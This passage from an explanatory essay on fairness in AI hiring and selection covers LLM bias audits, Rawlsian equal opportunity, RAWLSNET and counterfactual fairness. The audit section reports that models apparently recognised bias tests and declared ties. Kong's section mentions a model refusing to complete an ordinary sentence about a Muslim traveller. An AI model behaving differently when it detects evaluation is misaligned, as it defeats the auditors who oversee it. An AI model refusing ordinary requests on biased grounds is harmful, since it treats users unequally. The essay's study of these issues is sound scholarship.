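These biases could cancel in practice. If one employer used GPT-3.5 Turbo and another used Llama 3.1 8B for the same number of similar applications, the combined racial gap would be less than half a point, even though both models discriminate.

Karvonen and Marks found that gaps between groups can depend on how realistic the test is. With simple prompts, models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little bias. When the prompts described a real company's culture or limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even though every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

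More recent models did better in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The shortlisting gap between Black and white names was only 0.2 points. Being listed first of four candidates improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any found for race.

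This is encouraging, but the result may have depended on the models detecting the test. When they ranked four identical résumés with names that suggested different races, they declared a tie every time, and when asked the purpose of the request, they usually said it was a test of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used disguised tests, in which the candidates' qualifications varied. Only 2% of the models' open-ended answers described these requests as tests of bias, and there was still no significant racial gap. However, the audit used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision and indicated race and sex only through names.

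The results for sex can reverse when models are asked about pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and planned about 1.49 million requests to five older models. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by an average of 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of the gap came from adjectives such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to play an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to play a senior expert.

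*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar they offered the man. Biases within one system can therefore cancel out. If a woman has a 55% chance of a job paying £36,000 and an equally qualified man has a 50% chance of the same job at £39,600, both have expected earnings of £19,800, so an auditor who compared only expected earnings would detect neither bias.

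Audits probably disagree partly because their tasks and prompts differ. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) evaluated 22 models across 70 professions and found that nearly all of them preferred women. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that six models gave female candidates lower scores when the job advertisement used assertive language, and that communal language partly reversed the penalty. Combining groups can also hide a bias. Keita and colleagues cite an audit of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. If Black women gain about as much as Black men lose, a comparison by race alone will show almost no difference.

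Changing the name on a résumé also cannot show whether the standard itself is unfair. A screener that rejects everyone with an employment gap will treat Emily and Ryan identically if their résumés match, but it will still turn away many capable people who stopped work to care for a child.

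## Whether a single decision rule can deliver equal life chances

By the time an employer's software reads a résumé, the applicant has been through school and perhaps years of work. Rawls's principle concerns the institutions that shape people from birth onward. A hiring algorithm usually makes a single decision, so even a very fair algorithm may do little to equalise people's prospects over a lifetime.

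### The argument that it is already too late

In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Falaah Arif Khan, Eleni Manis and Julia Stoyanovich read Rawls as wanting children with the same talent and motivation to have the same chances to develop as they grow up. They point out that an algorithm choosing between adults cannot change how those adults grew up. Computer scientists therefore turned the principle into a rule for assessing applicants, which judges them by talent and motivation and ignores qualifications that reflect unequal chances. In practice they used statistical parity or equality of odds, and assumed that talent and motivation are equally common in every group.

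The three writers doubt that anyone can ignore part of a qualification. They imagine a child from a circus family who has a gift for acrobatics. The child practises, the parents notice and teach more, and the child practises harder. Because upbringing and effort reinforce each other, nobody can say how much of the skill comes from each. Employers also need people who can do the job now, rather than people who could have done it after a better childhood.

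Winning one contest also brings training that helps in the next. Suppose talented poor children get through each of four stages (a selective school, a university, a first job and a promotion) at 90% of the rate of talented rich children. Every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but 0.9⁴ is about 0.66, so a talented poor child has only about two-thirds of a talented rich child's chance of getting through all four.

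The argument is strongest against decisions made late in a career. A university place rewards schoolwork, but it is also a chance to become qualified, and an algorithm that allocates nursery places affects people even earlier in life. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* accepts this and puts decisions on a spectrum, from rewarding existing qualifications to distributing chances to develop new ones. In one example near the middle of the spectrum, a law firm shortlists every certified paralegal who applies, chooses by lottery whom to interview, and trains those it hires.

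The lottery conflicts with formal equality, which rules out drawing lots when an employer could tell the better candidates from the worse. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a possible defence from the philosopher John Broome, who held that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. But the best-qualified paralegal would deny that the claims are equal. Broome also thought it implausible that people with slightly weaker claims should have no chance at all, but that supports a weighted lottery rather than an equal one.

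### Looking back and looking ahead

In *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022) classify ideals of equal opportunity by whether they concern a single contest or people's chances over a lifetime, and by whether they focus on what people have done or on what they will be able to do.

| | Backward-facing | Forward-facing |
|---|---|---|
| Fair contests | Formal equality: reward the qualifications people already have | "Formal-plus" equality: correct a test that underestimates some groups |
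| Fair life chances | Luck egalitarianism: correct for past bad luck, then reward effort | Rawls: equalise the future prospects of equally talented people |

If an entrance test underestimates poor pupils, the ideal Joseph Fishkin calls "formal-plus" requires giving them enough extra points to make the prediction accurate. Arif Khan and colleagues treat equality of odds as a version of this ideal, and so as a standard for contests. They therefore disagree with Heidari and colleagues, who treat equality of odds as a version of Rawls's principle.

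They use the same classification to explain the COMPAS dispute. They think that requiring a score to mean the same thing in each group rewards past conduct, while requiring equal error rates aims at a fair estimate of the future. The two requirements conflict when the groups' underlying rates of reoffending differ. In their view, this difference is a sign of unequal life chances. Their account of the conflict is not very convincing, because a COMPAS score predicts reoffending whichever requirement one applies to it. Different rates also need not show that Rawls's principle has failed. In Gomberg's version of a just society, the rich succeed more often because more of them are ambitious.

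The procedure based on Rawls is more useful. Two groups take a college entrance test, and one scores lower because of its circumstances, not its talent. The college ranks applicants within their own group, as Roemer proposed, and treats those at the same percentile as equally talented. A luck egalitarian would admit two such applicants and do nothing more. The Rawlsian college also considers how they will do after admission. The applicant from the disadvantaged group will probably have to work harder to do equally well, so the college gives that student tutoring and a scholarship, aiming to make the two students' prospects equal in the next contest.

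This reflects Rawls's concern with development better than any comparison of selection rates, but most of the improvement comes from the tutoring, not the selection. The procedure also relies on a percentile that the luck egalitarian reads as effort and the Rawlsian reads as talent, although a test score usually reflects both. Arif Khan and colleagues leave out ambition when they restate the principle as equal prospects for the equally talented. Under this version, the college cannot hold stunted ambition against anyone, but it also has no reason to prefer a keen student to an equally talented one who does not want to study.

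### RAWLSNET

Liu, Shafi and colleagues (2021), in *RAWLSNET*, instead ask what would have to change earlier for people's later job prospects to be equal. Their program uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each factor to the factors it affects, and each factor has a table of probabilities. In their main example, talent and family status affect test scores, test scores and family status affect college admission, and college and family status affect who gets a good job.

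The program works as follows:

1. The user supplies a network, or data from which the program can learn one.
2. The user lists the factors that justify unequal results, such as talent, and the sensitive factors that do not, such as family status. The user also names the position at stake and one earlier decision to change, here college admission.
3. For each level of talent, the program writes an equation requiring the chance of a good job to be the same whatever a person's family status.
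4. It solves the equations by changing only the probabilities of college admission. The arrows and all the other probabilities stay fixed.
5. If no valid probabilities solve the equations, it finds the ones that come closest. The user can also add limits, such as a maximum number of college places.

In symbols, the program requires P(*q* | *j*) = P(*q* | *j*, *s*), where *q* is getting the position, *j* stands for the justifying factors and *s* for the sensitive ones. This has the same form as the economists' condition, but Liu and colleagues apply it to the later job rather than to the decision they are changing.

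A simplified, made-up example leaves out test scores and looks only at talented people. Colleges admit 60% of the rich and 40% of the poor. Rich graduates have a 70% chance of a good job and rich non-graduates 30%, while the figures for the poor are 60% and 20%. Overall, the rich have a 54% chance and the poor 36%. Admitting 85% of the poor would raise their chance to 54% too. But if colleges admitted 80% of the rich, they would have to admit 105% of the poor to equalise their prospects, so no admissions policy could do it.

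Liu and colleagues tried the program on four cases. In the college example it equalised job prospects, but with admissions capped at 50% it could only narrow the gap. The table gives some results from the other three.

| People compared | Decision changed | Chances before | Chances after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good leaders from political / other families, seeking election | Campaign funding | 74.1% / 42.3% | 68.2% / 62.6% |
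| Men / women with doctorates, seeking promotion | Work-life balance | 40.2% / 36.5% | 34.8% / 34.8% |
| Men / women with high school scores, seeking a good salary | Internships | 61.9% / 33.9% | 47.8% / 47.8% |

The election example uses invented probabilities, the promotion example uses synthetic data from IBM, and the salary example uses data from real students in India. In the election example, an exact solution would have required seven of the eight funding probabilities to be greater than one. In the promotion example, men and women with doctorates became equal because both did worse. The equations permit this because they require only that chances be equal.

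These figures assume the networks are right, and nobody has tested whether giving more women internships would raise their pay this much. The networks also need a measure of talent. The promotion example uses education, which is a qualification and not native talent, and Liu and colleagues warn that even early school scores reflect family background. They suggest that experts try a policy on several plausible networks and do more research if it works in some but fails badly in others.

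### Does RAWLSNET respect formal equality?

Liu and colleagues want to equalise prospects without violating formal equality of opportunity. They therefore change only decisions made before hiring, so that talented people from poor families become better qualified and employers can still choose on merit. They argue that a college place is not itself one of the well-paid positions that formal equality governs. Someone who thinks colleges should also choose the best-qualified applicants would disagree.

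A more serious problem is that the program uses college admissions to offset bias in hiring but leaves that bias in place. In the main example, family status affects hiring directly, so employers may prefer a rich graduate to an equally qualified poor one. Prospects become equal because two biases cancel out, much as they do in the society of two hostile groups. In the constructed example, a poor graduate still has a 60% chance of a good job and a rich one 70%. If employers began to treat the poor as they treat the rich, talented poor people would have a 64% chance overall and talented rich people 54%. Under the program, colleges should then admit fewer of the poor.

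Taylor's account of affirmative action offers a partial defence because it allows people held back by injustice to receive extra help before a competition, though that help cannot replace fair hiring.

The objection from stunted ambition is harder to assess, because Liu and colleagues list ambition with talent as a justifying factor but omit it from all four examples. In the society where girls learn that law is no career for a lady, ambitious men and women each have a 50% chance, so the program changes nothing if the user enters ambition as a justifying factor. If the user leaves ambition out, the program compares all talented people, calculates chances of 40% for men and 10% for women, and tries to close the gap. Like Roemer's rule, it would make the same correction even if no prejudice were involved.

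A better network would treat ambition as affected by upbringing, and make schooling the decision that the user can change. The user could then work out what teaching would give talented girls and boys equal prospects. This comes closer to Arneson's amendment than any rule for law firms could, because it puts the remedy in the school. But the user would still have to decide which differences in ambition are unfair, since the program accepts the user's list of justifying factors.

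### Counterfactual fairness

Other computer scientists use causal models to judge the decision itself. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. They apply this definition to predictions of success at law school.

Suppose an entrance test gives 10 points for each unit of studiousness, and white applicants get another 10 points from better schooling. A Black applicant scores 70, so their studiousness is 7. A white applicant with the same studiousness would have scored 80. If the pass mark is 75, the decision depends on race and is counterfactually unfair. Admitting everyone with a studiousness of at least 7 would be fair by this standard, as long as race does not affect studiousness.

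If prejudice has made some pupils less studious, the model must include an arrow from race to studiousness, and the law school may no longer rely on studiousness. Counterfactual fairness can therefore detect stunted ambition among applicants, which equality of odds cannot. It can also detect cancelling bigotry if an auditor applies it to each employer separately, because each would have treated a rejected applicant differently had that person belonged to the other group. But it does not help women who never apply, and it forbids harmless influences as well as prejudiced ones. Path-specific versions forbid only some causal routes, so someone must again judge which influences are unfair.

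It is also unclear which counterfactual to consider, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the user must choose. Changing only the name on a woman's application tests for prejudice in the selector. Imagining that she had grown up as a boy takes her whole education into account, and makes the answer much more speculative.

The causal model may add less than it seems to. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies statistical parity, and that a trivial modification can make any algorithm with statistical parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this equivalence. A counterfactually fair rule can violate parity when groups differ in who applies. If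 only the most studious Black pupils apply to the law school, admitting people by studiousness alone will select a larger share of Black applicants than of other applicants.

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, in *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, ask whether counterfactual fairness ensures substantive equality of opportunity. By this they mean that positions go to the best-qualified applicants and that everyone has had enough opportunity to become qualified. They give two examples to show that the standards differ:

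- **Law school.** A city assigns pupils at random to two high schools with the same racial mix, only one of which offers pre-law courses. A law school then selects people who passed those courses. Changing an applicant's race would not change the decision, so it is counterfactually fair, but pupils at the other school never had a chance to qualify.
- **Internship.** An employer needs interns who speak English and Spanish. Every student could have taken Spanish classes, but many Hispanic students learned it at home. A Spanish test is counterfactually unfair because ethnicity affects the scores, yet everyone had the opportunity to learn.

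The law school example also conflicts with Rawls's principle on Arneson's broad reading, because equally talented and ambitious pupils have unequal prospects. The internship example is less decisive. A Hispanic student with little interest in the internship may speak Spanish anyway, while an equally talented and uninterested classmate does not. Their prospects differ, so there is an inequality under both the broad reading and counterfactual fairness. Castro and colleagues conclude that no measure they examined fits an ideal of equality in every context. They don't reject causal reasoning, and *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (Castro 2024) applies Broome's theory of fairness in counterfactual terms.

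### Equality in social relations

In *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, the philosopher Youjin Kong (2025) thinks the debate has focused too much on distribution. Kong distinguishes allocative harms, such as losing a job or income, from representational harms, which reinforce a group's lower social rank. For example, translation software may turn "She is a doctor" into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and back into English as "He is a doctor". The software repeats the idea that doctors are men, even though nobody has lost a job.

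Following Elizabeth Anderson, Kong argues that such outputs are wrong because they support hierarchies in which some groups enjoy more esteem than others, or have their interests taken more seriously. Kong rejects the reply that respect is just another good to distribute equally, because respect is a relationship between people and cannot be divided into shares. Attempts to balance outputs can also go badly wrong. Google's Gemini produced pictures of an Asian Nazi soldier after the company tried to make its images more diverse. In another case, a language model refused to finish a sentence about Mohammed boarding a plane but completed one about John by saying he flew to Hawaii.

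Kong adds that pictures of male chief executives may discourage girls from pursuing that career. If so, representational harm is one cause of stunted ambition, and it occurs long before any hiring algorithm processes an application. Kong's objection to the pictures does not depend on this effect, because they would present women as less suited to power even if they discouraged no one.

Kong's account resembles Lindblom's reading of Rawls, which also makes equal standing central. It has more trouble with the society of two hostile groups, because neither group ranks above the other. Kong could say that each group dominates the other inside its own firms, but this would place the wrong in particular institutions rather than in the structure of society. Kong also does not want to abandon distributive equality. YouTube creators sued over software that they said had marked safe LGBTQ videos as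 adult content. They complained of lost advertising income, but the label was also degrading. Kong thinks a theory of fairness has to explain both harms.

### What a limited criterion can do

Someone who accepts all these criticisms can still defend a modest test for a decision of limited scope. Kong describes how Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan do this in their textbook on fairness and machine learning. They associate Rawls's principle with a broad view of equal opportunity that mainly concerns institutions such as schools. For algorithms, they prefer a middle view, which holds that decision-makers should discount differences in qualifications that result from past injustice. They connect this view with equal error rates, but equal error rates do not themselves discount such differences, since a group with fewer suitable applicants still gets fewer places.

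*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* also defends formal standards for some purposes, although it argues that selection comes too late. A bank needs to know whether a borrower will repay, and it is not primarily responsible for improving people's finances. It can still ignore race and check that its predictions are equally accurate for each group. But its decision has later effects, because a very high interest rate makes default more likely, and a default makes the next loan harder to get.

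Expecting too much from one rule can also be harmful. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) proves that one prominent definition of fairness would require a college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their academic qualifications. It warns that formal criteria can harm the groups they are meant to protect. A developer who invokes Rawls's principle should also explain why it suits the decision in question, and *Measuring the right thing* criticises Buijsman for relying on Rawls's influence instead.

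At the company with 94 traineeships, equality of odds gives suitable poor applicants no worse a chance than suitable rich ones, which is worth doing whatever the schools are like. But no selection rule can raise the number of suitable poor applicants from 30 to 60, the number among the rich. That would take better schools, or training for some of the 70 poor applicants who are not yet suitable.
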